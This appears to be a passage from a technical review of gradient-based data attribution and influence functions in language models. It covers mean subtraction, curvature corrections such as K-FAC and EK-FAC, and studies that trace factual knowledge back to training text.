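Plain gradients have a common component too: the average gradient, which made even random pairs look similar in the study of translations. Its size varies by layer. In the news network that Yeh and colleagues trained, the average cosine between the gradients of two different texts was 0.035 in the first layer, 0.075 in the second, 0.21 in the third and 0.23 in the last, so a cosine of 0.2 would be high in the first layer but slightly below average in the last.

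Some of the similarity between texts' gradients comes from the form of the answer. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true/false, multiple choice and JSON (a format for structured data). They then compared the average gradient directions of the resulting 35 datasets in eight models. Different benchmarks in the same format had a cosine similarity near 0.4, but the same benchmark in two kinds of format had a cosine similarity near 0.

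These figures are corrected for noise in the individual gradients, so the raw cosines between examples are lower. They are also averages over all pairs of questions from two datasets, and nearly all of those pairs combine different questions, so they don't show that one fact has unrelated gradients in two formats. The result does show that a shared format can produce similarity between questions that have no content in common. If every query in a study of facts is a short sentence to complete, their gradients may all share a component that comes from the format.

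A common component can have real effects, as Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B. For each attribute, such as home town, group A's answers came from one half of a list and group B's from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. The model's recall of the facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, and then slowly declined. The recovery happened even though the fine-tuning data did not include those facts.

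Palit and colleagues explain this with keys and error signals. In a simplified model, each fact's key combines a component μ that all facts share with a component e_i of its own:

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i.

The individual components are nearly at right angles, so any two keys have a cosine of about α. With α = 0.5, even unrelated facts have keys with a cosine of about 0.5. Training on a new fact changes the hidden state of every old fact in proportion to this overlap. Since the new answers all come from the same half of the list, their error signals are partly aligned and move the hidden states of all the old facts in the same direction. This makes answers from B's half more likely for every query.

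Palit and colleagues tested the explanation in the transformer by splitting the change in the model's output for each old fact into the average change for facts about the same attribute and a remainder specific to that fact. When they subtracted the average, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. When they kept only the average, recall still collapsed and recovered, but the collapse was shallower. The facts about A were therefore still in the model during the collapse.

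A similar intervention worked in OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Fine-tuning it on invented people again reduced its recall of facts it had known. Palit and colleagues then removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. Removing the strongest direction also lowered recall of the new facts. They tested only one pretrained model.

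They didn't compute gradient similarities, but their equation for the common shift contains the same product of keys and error signals. Applied to the scores, it implies that each new fact has roughly the same negative dot product with every old fact about A. This correctly predicts that the model will get worse at the old facts together, but it doesn't show that any particular new fact is stored with any particular old one. The score also can't predict the recovery, because it describes a single small step and the recovery depends on what the model learns later.

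### Subtracting the mean

The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean gradient of many facts from each gradient before computing the cosine. Subtracting the mean of all facts removes what they all have in common. Subtracting the mean of facts with the same relation, as Palit and colleagues did with the changes in their model's outputs, also removes the similarity due to the relation. The mean has to include many facts, because subtracting it introduces a negative cosine between gradients that were at right angles. For n such gradients of equal length, subtracting their own mean gives every pair a cosine of −1/(n − 1), which is negligible for 1,000 facts but −0.5 for three.

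Subtracting the mean removes the common component, which is right when the question is whether two facts have a connection that most other pairs don't. But a developer who wants to know which answers will change during training should keep that component, because it causes some of the change.

### Matched baselines

Even after we subtract the mean, two facts can score high because they share a subject, relation, answer word or length. To rule this out, we can compare each pair with a control pair that shares the same feature but lacks the connection we are studying.

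| Shared feature | Pair of interest | Control pair |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | DiCaprio's citizenship and his language | DiCaprio's citizenship and his year of birth |
| Relation | Prince's sibling is Tyka Nelson; Tyka Nelson's sibling is Prince | Prince's sibling is Tyka Nelson; Venus Williams's sibling is Serena Williams |
| Answer | DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria; the male lead in *Titanic* is a citizen of Syria | DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria; Damascus is a city in Syria |
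| Length | Two related facts with three-token answers | Two unrelated facts with three-token answers |

Suppose the gradients for DiCaprio's citizenship and language have a cosine of 0.60, and those for two random facts have a cosine of 0.10. If the gradients for his citizenship and year of birth have a cosine of 0.55, nearly all of the 0.50 difference comes from the shared subject. Many pairs share several features. The two sibling facts about Prince also share both names, and their control pair doesn't, so a high score for them could still be due to the names.

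Two studies include controls of this kind. Akyürek and colleagues noticed that gradient scores tend to pick out texts with the same answer as the query, so they added 100 random examples with that answer to each list of candidates. A baseline that gave every text with the right answer the same score had a mean reciprocal rank of 14.5, compared with 48.6 and 62.4 for the gradient scores, so the gradients had captured more than the answer word. Kim and colleagues used 280 pairs of datasets that shared neither questions nor a type of format. The average cosine was −0.001, which confirmed that zero was the right reference point in their setting.

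Kim and colleagues also left out the embedding and output matrices so that shared answer tokens couldn't raise the scores. This removes the tokens' direct effect but not their indirect effect, because the error signal reaches the other layers through the output matrix, so a control with the same answer is still necessary.

### What a study should report

Readers can interpret a gradient similarity between two facts only if they know:

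- which weights it covers, and what the similarity and gradient lengths are in each layer
- whether it is a dot product or a cosine, and whether the researchers normalised each layer or the whole gradient
- which answers they scored, how many tokens these have, how likely the model found them, and whether the loss is a sum or an average over tokens
- whether they rescaled the gradients for an optimiser, and for which of the two facts
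- whether they subtracted a mean, and from which set of facts it came
- how high matched control pairs score.

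## What changes when the curvature of the loss is taken into account?

Subtracting the mean gradient removes one direction that all facts share. Correcting for curvature scales down every direction in weight space according to how steeply the training loss rises along it. The corrected score is the influence function from statistics. The correction can turn a cosine of 0.98 into a score of exactly zero, and an apparent conflict between two facts into agreement.

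### From reweighting an example to the inverse Hessian

Start with a model whose weights θ* minimise the average loss J(θ) over N training examples. Now count one example, x, slightly more than the others by adding (ε/N) L_x(θ) to the average, where L_x is the loss on x and ε is a small number. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, derive the effect from the fact that the slope must be zero at the new minimum, θ(ε):

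∇J(θ(ε)) + (ε/N) ∇L_x(θ(ε)) = 0.

As ε grows from zero, the minimum moves, and the first term changes by the Hessian H times that movement. The second term grows at the rate g_x/N. The two changes must cancel, so

dθ/dε = −(1/N) H⁻¹ g_x.

Setting ε to −1 removes x from the training data and moves the weights by about (1/N) H⁻¹ g_x. As with a single training step, we take the dot product with g_y, the gradient of another example, and find that removing x raises the loss on y by about

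(1/N) g_yᵀ H⁻¹ g_x.

The factor 1/N is the same for every pair, so we can drop it and call g_yᵀ H⁻¹ g_x the influence of x on y. If the influence is positive, training on x helps the model predict y. The formula applies to any two facts, even if x is not in the training data, because it also estimates the effect of adding x with a small weight.

If H is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the dot product, g_y · g_x. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes uncorrected gradient scores this way. Using the dot product to estimate influence therefore assumes that the training loss has the same curvature in every direction and that no two weights interact.

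### A cosine of 0.98 and an influence of zero

Suppose a model has two weights that don't interact, and the loss has a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The inverse Hessian then divides the product of the two gradients' first entries by 100 and leaves the product of their second entries unchanged.

| Gradient of x | Gradient of y | Cosine | Dot product | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
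| (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 0.98 | 99 | 100/100 − 1 = 0 |
| (10, 2) | (−10, 2) | −0.92 | −96 | −100/100 + 4 = 3 |

The gradients for x and y, (10, 1) and (10, −1), point in almost the same direction because their large first components are equal. But changing the first weight sharply raises the loss on the rest of the training data, so if x counts for more in training, the first weight moves by only 0.1 for every 1 that the second moves. The change in the first weight lowers the loss on y, and the change in the second raises it by the same amount, so the loss on y stays the same.

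The gradients (10, 2) and (−10, 2) show the reverse. They have opposite signs for the weight that can hardly move and the same sign for the one that moves easily. Their cosine is negative, which suggests that training on x will harm y, but the loss on y is lower once the model reaches its new minimum.

### One step or a long training run

The dot product and the influence function are both right, but about different moments. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, connect them by tracking how the effect of one example builds up during training, a technique called unrolled differentiation. Let −r be the shift in the weights that the extra weight on x has caused so far. If every step uses all the training data and we again ignore the factor 1/N, then

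r_new = r + η g_x − η H r.

The term η g_x is the push from x, and η H r is the pull of the training data back towards the old minimum. After one step, r is η g_x, so the effect on y is η times the dot product. After many steps, r stops changing at H r = g_x, which gives r = H⁻¹ g_x, and the effect on y is given by the influence function.

With the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) and a step size of 0.001, the fall in the loss on y, per unit of extra weight on x, develops as follows:

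| Steps | 1 | 50 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the loss on y | 0.099 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.007 |

The better measure for facts depends on how the model learns them. The dot product is more relevant when a developer briefly fine-tunes a model on new facts alone, because no other data counteract the changes to its weights, while the influence function is more relevant when the new facts are part of a long training run that includes the original data.

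### What GGN, K-FAC and EK-FAC leave out

The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. Researchers simplify it in several steps, and each step drops some information.

The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix (GGN) keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs, but leaves out the curvature of the network itself by treating the outputs as a linear function of the weights. Hong and colleagues show that the missing part is multiplied by the model's prediction errors, so it shrinks as the model fits its data.

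For the loss used in language modelling, the GGN is also the average of g gᵀ over the training texts, with the answers drawn from the model's own predictions. The curvature is therefore high in directions where many texts have large gradients, and the correction discounts those directions.

The block-diagonal GGN leaves out interactions between layers. If a change in one layer cancels a change in another, the two together hardly affect the loss, but the block-diagonal version still adds up the increases in loss that each would cause alone.

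K-FAC also simplifies the curvature within each layer. A token's gradient in a layer is δkᵀ, so the exact curvature depends on which keys occur with which error signals. K-FAC treats the two as independent and averages over each separately. Suppose that, for one weight, the key entry k and the error signal δ are both 2 for half of the tokens and both 0 for the rest. The true curvature is the average of k²δ², which is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the average of k² by the average of δ² and gets 2 × 2 = 4. If k is instead 2 for one half of the tokens and δ is 2 for the other half, with both 0 elsewhere, the true curvature is 0 and K-FAC still gives 4.

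In return, the matrices become much smaller. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a curvature block with 10¹² entries, and K-FAC replaces it with two matrices of a million entries each. The corrected score for two single tokens also splits neatly:

(k_xᵀ A⁻¹ k_y)(δ_xᵀ S⁻¹ δ_y),

where A is the average of kkᵀ and S is the average of δδᵀ. This is the earlier product of key similarity and error similarity, with each factor corrected separately. If all keys share a component, as in the simplified model of Palit and colleagues, A is large in that direction and the correction discounts it.

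EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the actual curvature along each of them. It still ignores interactions between those directions and can't correct them if they are wrong. Both methods are usually limited to a network's linear and convolutional layers.

### Damping

In a large network, the curvature in many directions is close to zero, and dividing by it would produce enormous scores. Researchers therefore add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, a step called damping. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) explain in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that damping has the same effect as adding a penalty for moving away from the current weights.

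Damping also determines how much of the correction remains. We can turn the influence into a cosine by dividing it by the square root of the product of each fact's influence on itself. For (10, 1) and (10, −1), the result depends on λ:

| λ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected cosine | 0 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

When the damping λ is large, the damped curvature matrix is nearly a multiple of the identity, so the score is close to the plain cosine similarity. A curvature-corrected similarity is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report λ and how it compares with typical curvatures in the model.

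Researchers also need to report which texts they used to estimate the curvature. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a sample of one million texts because the full training set was too large, and they note that a different selection changes the scores. For many models, outside researchers don't know the training data at all.

### Does better curvature give better scores?

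Hong and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. The networks had one to eight layers and classified 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits. For each setting, they drew 100 random halves of the 1,617 training images and trained 50 networks on each half. They measured the rank correlation between the predicted effects on the test images and the actual effects, averaged over the 50 networks.

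More accurate estimates of the curvature generally gave better predictions. The exact Hessian did about as well as the GGN or better, and the block-diagonal GGN, EK-FAC and K-FAC came next, in that order. The differences were smaller in networks trained for longer.

The size of an approximation error was a poor guide to how much it reduced prediction quality. In eight-layer networks that had made only 10 passes through the data, replacing the Hessian with the GGN accounted for 3.5% of K-FAC's total approximation error but 72% of the drop in prediction quality. After 1,000 passes, that step accounted for only 5% of the drop, while ignoring interactions between layers accounted for 47%. The paper's abstract attributes most of both the error and the drop in quality to K-FAC's inaccurate curvature values, which EK-FAC corrects. The paper's tables support this for the error in most settings, but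 those values never account for more than 46% of the drop in quality.

It is uncertain whether the results carry over to transformers, which use the same weights for every token and have attention and embeddings. The interactions between layers grew strongly with depth, and language models have dozens of layers. Hong and colleagues do cite a theoretical result that such interactions become negligible when a model chooses among very many outputs, as language models do. But that result covers only untrained networks with at most one hidden layer. Their ranking also leaves out the plain dot product, so it doesn't show how much any correction improves on it.

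Kreer and colleagues did make that comparison in a language model, though a tiny one with 14 million weights. They fine-tuned it on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts and measured how well each method predicted the losses on other texts. (They call the uncorrected scores GradSim, but these are dot products of loss gradients, not the cosine that Qin and colleagues use.)

| Method | Average rank correlation | Standard deviation |
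|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected gradient scores | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Local Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 |

EK-FAC's advantage over the uncorrected scores is small compared with the spread, though it was clearer in the image experiments. Sindlinger and colleagues compared methods in GPT-2-type models and found that uncorrected scores were consistently the weakest. They also found no clear benefit from using EK-FAC instead of K-FAC, so the ranking from the digit networks may not fully hold.

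### Objections to influence functions

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss rises in every direction from there. Neither is true of a typical large network. Developers stop training before the loss has levelled off, so retraining without one example also changes the weights because training continues. The Hessian is often singular, which means that the curvature is zero in some directions and the inverse doesn't exist. The curvature may be negative in other directions, which would reverse the sign of the contribution from those directions.

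Influence functions match retraining well for simple models such as logistic regression but often poorly for neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the original form performs poorly in practice. Bae and colleagues traced the mismatch to five causes. Most of it arises because the formula starts from the trained weights instead of random ones, damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones, and the network hasn't finished training. The other two causes, the linear approximation and errors in computing the inverse, matter much less, by at least a factor of ten in most of the networks they tested.

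Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give a fairly accurate answer to a different question. Suppose we change how much x counts, but penalise changes in the model's predictions for the training data and in its parameters. The current model is then an exact minimum as long as x keeps its original weight, even if training stopped early. They call the response to reweighting x under these penalties the proximal Bregman response function, after the Bregman divergence, which measures the change in predictions. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the damped GGN gives the exact influence for this problem, rather than an approximate influence for the original one. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* takes the same approach.

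This may be the better question for knowledge editing, because someone editing a model wants to know what else will change if it learns a new fact while its other predictions stay the same. AlphaEdit enforces a similar constraint for its protected facts, so a curvature-corrected score should predict its side effects better than the plain cosine does, but none of the editing studies discussed so far has tested this.

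Mlodozeniec and colleagues raise a different problem. Two training runs on the same data produce different models because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. If we remove one example and retrain once, we can't tell how much of the change is due to the missing example. Averaging over many runs can also hide an effect. In one of their small regression tasks, removing one data point hardly changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

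One proposed approach is to predict how the whole distribution of trained models changes. Under certain assumptions, influence functions provably approximate the result of unrolled differentiation after long training, even if the loss has many minima. This justifies influence functions without assuming a single minimum, but it doesn't make the effect of one example any more stable from run to run.

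The predictions can also fail in larger language models. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion weights and used EK-FAC to find the examples that most affected whether a model declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. But rewriting their answers changed the models' behaviour more than rewriting the answers of random examples did. The high-scoring examples evidently mattered, but the scores didn't reliably predict the effect of reweighting them, which is what an influence function is supposed to estimate. Removing influential sentences had the expected effect in the grammar experiments by Dai and colleagues, but those models were far smaller and trained from scratch.

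### Sampling nearby weights instead of inverting the Hessian

One can avoid computing the Hessian by changing the weights at random and observing which losses change together. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (*The Loss Kernel*, 2025) sample many sets of weights that stay close to the trained model and keep the training loss low. They record the loss on two inputs for each set of weights, then compute the covariance of the two losses across the samples. If the losses tend to rise and fall together, the same weight changes affect both inputs.

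This measure accounts for curvature automatically, because samples with a low training loss can't be far from the trained weights in steep directions. In the two-weight example, the first weight would have a variance of 1/100 and the second a variance of 1. For the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1), the covariance is 10 × 10 / 100 − 1 = 0, the same as the influence. Kreer and colleagues use the negative of this covariance as their local Bayesian influence function. They show that if the loss is shaped like a simple bowl near the trained weights, the function's leading term is the damped influence function, apart from the sign convention.

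The covariance also includes effects that a single quadratic approximation misses. This could help with well-learned facts. Their gradients are nearly zero, so a small change in the weights hardly affects them, but a larger change might make the model forget them.

Adam and colleagues prove that the covariance is zero if a model handles two tasks with separate weights and the training examples for each task depend only on that task's weights. They also trained a small transformer on addition and division modulo 97, using different symbols for each operation. The covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, while those within each operation were much larger. This result is consistent with the theory, but Adam and colleagues did not independently establish that the model used separate weights. They say that fully separate weights may be unrealistic in deep networks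 and that their measure shows correlation, not causation.

In a language model with 2.8 billion weights, Kreer and colleagues found high correlations between tokens with related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three". But despite the theoretical advantage of sampling, their measure made worse predictions than the uncorrected scores in the fine-tuning test on Wikipedia, even after a wide search for good sampling settings. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling in language models.

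### What the correction can and cannot repair

The correction is most useful for reducing the weight of gradient components that most training texts share, such as those due to a common sentence format. Suppose two facts share a component of length 2 that all facts have, and another of length 1 that only 1% of facts have. If the curvature in each direction is the component's squared length times the share of facts that have the component, the curvatures are 4 and 0.01. The components contribute 4 and 1 to the dot product. Dividing by the curvature makes their contributions to the influence 4/4 = 1 and 1/0.01 = 100. *Steering by Influence* describes the correction as favouring influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the whole model.

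However, the rare component could be anything that few facts share. It might come from a stored record of DiCaprio's citizenship that both answers use, or equally from the answer word "Syria" or his name. The correction amplifies all of these, so matched control pairs are still necessary. It also isn't an obvious fix for the high similarity between "DiCaprio is a citizen of" and "DiCaprio is not a citizen of", because the words they share are rare in the training data as a whole.

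The correction can make the similarity nonzero for facts that share no weights. Suppose the answer to x depends only on a weight u, and the answer to y only on a weight v. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the dot product is 0. If other training examples keep u and v nearly equal, raising u will gradually raise v too. For a training loss of ½(u² + v² + (u − v)²), the influence of x on y is 1/3 and the corrected cosine is 0.5. If u and v are in different layers, K-FAC and EK-FAC miss this connection because they ignore interactions between layers. The two answers change together during training on all the data, without using the same weights or a common stored item.

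## Do gradient methods find the training text behind a fact?

Gradient methods find some of the text from which a model learned a fact, but most of the sentences they rank highest don't state it. Searching for training text should be easier than comparing two different facts. When a model trains on "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", the update shifts the weights along that sentence's gradient. If the gradient of a query shows where the model stores the answer, it should involve the weights this update changed, and the sentence should score higher than text about anything else. The test is imperfect because researchers often compute the gradients of both the query and the sentence after training, when the model may already predict the fact well.

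### Stating a fact and supporting an answer

"The text behind a fact" can mean text that states the fact, or text without which the model would answer differently. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) use "attribution" for finding the first kind of text and "influence" for finding the second. A sentence can be one kind without being the other. If a thousand sentences state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, removing one of them probably won't change the model's answer. Akyürek and colleagues point out that a model could infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that gives his birthplace as Honolulu. Removing that sentence might change the answer even though it never mentions Hawaii.

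If a model stored each fact separately and learned it from the sentences that state it, the text that states a fact would be nearly the same as the text that influences the model's answer. Removing from the training data all the sentences that state the fact would remove the answer, and removing other text would barely change it.

### Word matching does better on real facts

Gradient methods are usually compared with BM25, a standard search formula that doesn't use the language model. It ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. On real facts, Akyürek and colleagues measured a mean reciprocal rank of 77.6 for BM25 and 62.4 for their best gradient scores. The set-up even favoured the gradient scores, because each list of candidates contained every sentence that stated the fact and at most 300 others, including BM25's top 100.

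The researchers suspected that the model already knew many of the facts before fine-tuning, which would make the gradients small. They therefore invented 5,000 entities with names like "entity-3300", linked them at random and fine-tuned the model on these links. Each entity had four names, two with Arabic and two with Roman numerals, to make word matching less useful. The gradient method always ranked a correct sentence first, for a score of 100, while BM25 scored 87.7. Gradients can evidently find the source of a fact if the model has just learned it and could not have inferred it from anything else.

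According to *FASTTRACK* (2024), BM25 can pick out sentences that share words with the query but contradict it, while the gradient method missed training examples that contained the right fact but had a different part of it as the answer ("Warsaw" instead of "Poland", for example). The gradient method's misses are expected, because different answers produce different error signals.

### TrackStar and one more training step

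Chang and colleagues searched on a much larger scale, training a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million web passages. Their gradient method, TrackStar, rescales each gradient with the optimiser's statistics, compresses it to about 65,000 numbers, corrects for curvature (estimated partly from the queries) and compares gradients by cosine similarity.

Researchers first searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for text behind 5,415 facts. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, had a mean reciprocal rank of 40.1 with 300 distractors per fact, but only 0.1 in the full search. To measure a retrieved sentence's influence, the researchers trained the finished model on it for one more step and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. They averaged this increase over the top ten sentences.

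| Sentences chosen by | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation as stating the fact | – | 0.52 |
| BM25 | 59.2 | 0.41 |
| Gradient dot product, uncorrected | 6.4 | 0.35 |
| Gradient cosine, uncorrected | 26.6 | 0.65 |
| TrackStar | 36.5 | 0.90 |

BM25 was far better at finding sentences that state the fact, but a training step on TrackStar's sentences raised the answer's probability more than twice as much as a step on BM25's. TrackStar's sentences also raised it more than the sentences annotated as stating the fact. The pattern was the same when the search covered all 365 million web passages.

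However, this measure suits gradient methods, because a gradient product estimates almost the same thing, the effect of one more training step. It also differs from the effect of removing text. Another step on a sentence that the model has already learned from may change the model little, even though it might never have learned the fact without that sentence. Chang and colleagues used the extra step because retraining a model of this size for each test would have taken too much compute.

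Removal experiments suggest that text found by word matching matters more than the table implies. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) went back to early checkpoints of the OLMo 2 models, replaced chosen documents in the next stretch of training data and repeated the training on that stretch. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions that the original models had learned during the same stretch. Replacing the documents that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy on these questions by 13 to 42 percentage points. They did not try gradient methods, so it is unclear whether replacing TrackStar's choices would have lowered accuracy further.

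TrackStar's top-ranked passages give some idea of what else supports an answer. For moderately common facts, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and about another 40% matched at least part of the name of an entity in it. Asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered "Addis Ababa", but the top passage was about another Alemayehu, a political scientist in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model guesses from the association between names and countries. For a query about the native language of a writer with a Dutch name, the top passage gave only his birthplace, Amsterdam. Some results were irrelevant, such as a promotion for a comics podcast that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded.

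TrackStar more often found passages that state the facts when the model was larger or had trained for longer. Even in the largest model, though, the sentences with the most effect often did not state the fact.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence scores with EK-FAC to rank a sample of five million documents for 40 factual questions per model, on models with 7 and 35 billion weights. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. The larger model's questions were more obscure, such as when a particular library opened, so the lower figure doesn't show that larger models rely less on such documents. The sample may also have missed the relevant documents, and each model had answered half of its questions wrongly, so it may never have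 learned those facts.

Two other findings by Ruis and colleagues favour gradient methods. The documents' scores for one factual question were mostly uncorrelated with their scores for another, so the rankings weren't just lists of generally useful text. Some documents containing the answer were in Spanish or Portuguese, though names can look the same in several languages.

### Retraining without the supporting sentences

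None of these searches tested whether the model had learned the fact from the sentences that state it. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by removing those sentences and retraining from scratch. They used GPT-2-type models with about 356 million weights, one trained on 4.8 billion tokens from Wikipedia and the other on 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text.

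The facts come from BEAR, a benchmark in which the model ranks a list of possible answers, 32 on average. A fact counts as known only if the model ranks the right answer first for all three wordings of the query. Many of BEAR's 7,731 facts rarely appear in the training text, so Sindlinger and colleagues kept only facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten sentences. This left 601 facts for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia.

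For every fact the full model knew, they removed all sentences that mention both entities. They also removed sentences that mention only one of them, unless that entity occurs in 30,000 or more sentences, as France does. In total, they removed about 0.6% of the sentences in Common Corpus and 1.2% of those in Wikipedia.

| Training text | Facts tested | Known by the full model | Of these, lost after removal | Newly known after removal | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
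|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 601 | 113 | 52 | 30 | −3.7 |
| Wikipedia | 3,221 | 659 | 261 | 158 | −3.2 |

The retrained models lost 46% and 40% of the facts that the full models knew. The drops in accuracy, from 18.8% to 15.1% and from 20.5% to 17.3%, understate these losses because newly known facts made up for many of them. The full models also knew only about a fifth of the facts, so accuracy could not have fallen by more than about 20 points. In a smaller run on 1.3 billion tokens, the model lost 40 of 73 known facts and accuracy fell by 9.1 points.

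Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to weaker competition from wrong answers. Without the sentences about Warsaw, the model is less inclined to name "Warsaw" as the capital of the Czech Republic, so it can answer "Prague" instead. Some of the gains may also be due to chance. Each model was trained only once, and the full and filtered models were trained on their data in different orders, so some answers would have changed even if nothing had been removed. If all the gains were due to chance, a similar number of losses would be too, and the removal would explain the loss of only about 22 of the 113 facts and 103 of the 659. Retraining after removing the same number of randomly chosen sentences would show how much of the change is due to chance.

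Either way, more than half of the known facts survived the removal of nearly all the text that was supposed to have taught them.

### Which sentences score highest

Sindlinger and colleagues then tested whether gradient methods could find the removed sentences. They used only facts that the full model knew and the filtered model didn't, since these had the best claim to depend on the removed text. They compared three methods: an uncorrected gradient cosine, TrackStar and K-FAC. (They call the first GradSim. It is close to the measure of Qin and colleagues, but compares a query with training sentences, and compresses the gradients.)

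Sentences were ranked by their score for the correct statement, such as "Paris is in France", minus their score for a false one, such as "Paris is in Germany". At most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained both entities with the Common Corpus model, and at most 26% with the Wikipedia model. TrackStar did best on facts, and K-FAC was close behind. The uncorrected cosine was the weakest overall.

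These figures are far above chance, because only a tiny fraction of sentences mention both entities of a given fact. But they probably overstate what a full search would achieve, because the candidates were the supporting sentences and a sample of five million others. The full corpora contain roughly 30 to 40 times as many sentences.

BM25 did worse than the gradient methods here, but mainly because of the subtraction. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so subtracting one score from the other removes the match with "Paris". Ranking sentences by the correct statement alone improved BM25 substantially.

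The same gradient methods did better on some grammatical patterns. For statements like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained that construction. Removing all sentences with words like "himself" also lowered accuracy on reflexive pronouns from 75% to 50%, which is chance. The scores can therefore work in models this small, so model size alone doesn't fully explain the low figures for facts, although the gap might be narrower in larger models, as TrackStar's results suggest.

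With K-FAC on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top ten sentences contained both entities, and 66% contained just one. Others contained wording typical of the relation, such as "capital of", with a different country or no relevant name.

Very short texts were also common. Of the top sentences, 22% had no finite verb, and most of these named one of the right entities, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation. If every token's gradient has length 1, one token in a sentence has exactly the same gradient as the query, and all the other tokens are at right angles to it and to each other, then the cosine is 1/√n for a sentence of n tokens. That is 0.5 for four tokens but only 0.2 for 25, about the average length in their Wikipedia text. A 25-token sentence with two matching tokens still reaches only 0.38, so a bare mention of a city can outrank a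 full sentence about it.

Leaving out the normalisation isn't a solution, since the dot product often retrieved long, irrelevant passages when Chang and colleagues tried it. Even with the cosine, some repetitive passages score high because the repeated words all contribute to the gradient in the same direction. For the answer "English", one highly ranked passage was a website notice, repeated many times, saying that an entry was available only in English and other languages.

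### Why so many facts survived

The simplest explanation is that the filter missed some of the evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues matched aliases and words like "Polish", but they acknowledge that entities can appear in other forms. They also deliberately kept sentences that mention only a very common entity. If the model learned the fact from the remaining sentences, we can't infer anything about storage from the fact's survival. The model could still store the fact in its own place in the weights.

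A model might also get facts right by guessing. With 32 equally frequent answers, a model that always ranks the same one first would get 3% of the facts right with all three wordings. Sindlinger and colleagues report a much lower chance level, 0.04%, because they assume three independent guesses. Always ranking the same answer first would still not explain an accuracy of 15% to 17%. But a model could also guess from a person's name, as the Addis Ababa example suggests, even if it had never read about that person.

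A model can guess a fact correctly without storing it separately. It would only need to store a tendency that it uses for many people, such as a link between Ethiopian names and Addis Ababa. The gradient of such a "fact" would point to the weights behind that tendency, so a high score for text about other Ethiopians would be correct.

The third possibility is transfer from related facts, such as inferring Hawaii from Honolulu. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) also found that models recalled facts whose entities never appeared together in matched text, and attributed this to both guessing and transfer. If the model works out a birthplace from other facts about the person, changing one of those facts could change several answers. Those answers would really share information, but the birthplace would have no separate record to find.

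Comparing survival rates for subjects below and above the limit of 30,000 sentences would help to separate the explanations. For subjects below the limit, the filter removed nearly everything that named them, so transfer from other facts about them should be rare, and the model would have to rely on their names or on sentences the filter missed. More common subjects kept many of their sentences, so transfer is still possible.

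### Can a sentence about one entity support the fact?

A top ten full of single-entity sentences isn't necessarily an error if those sentences help the model answer, and there is good evidence that such text matters. In their experiments on facts, Nadkarni and colleagues first replaced documents that mention both entities. Accuracy on newly learned facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentions either entity, the models didn't learn the facts at all. Answers to other questions hardly changed in either case, even though the second intervention replaced 17% to 44% of the documents.

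*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a whole training run, in which suppressing the training signal linked to entities almost eliminated the model's ability to recall facts without a source text. Neither intervention isolates single-entity text, because both also affect the sentences that state the facts. Some single-entity text may also be necessary only because it teaches the model the name, since a model that has never read about Warsaw can't be expected to know which country it is the capital of.

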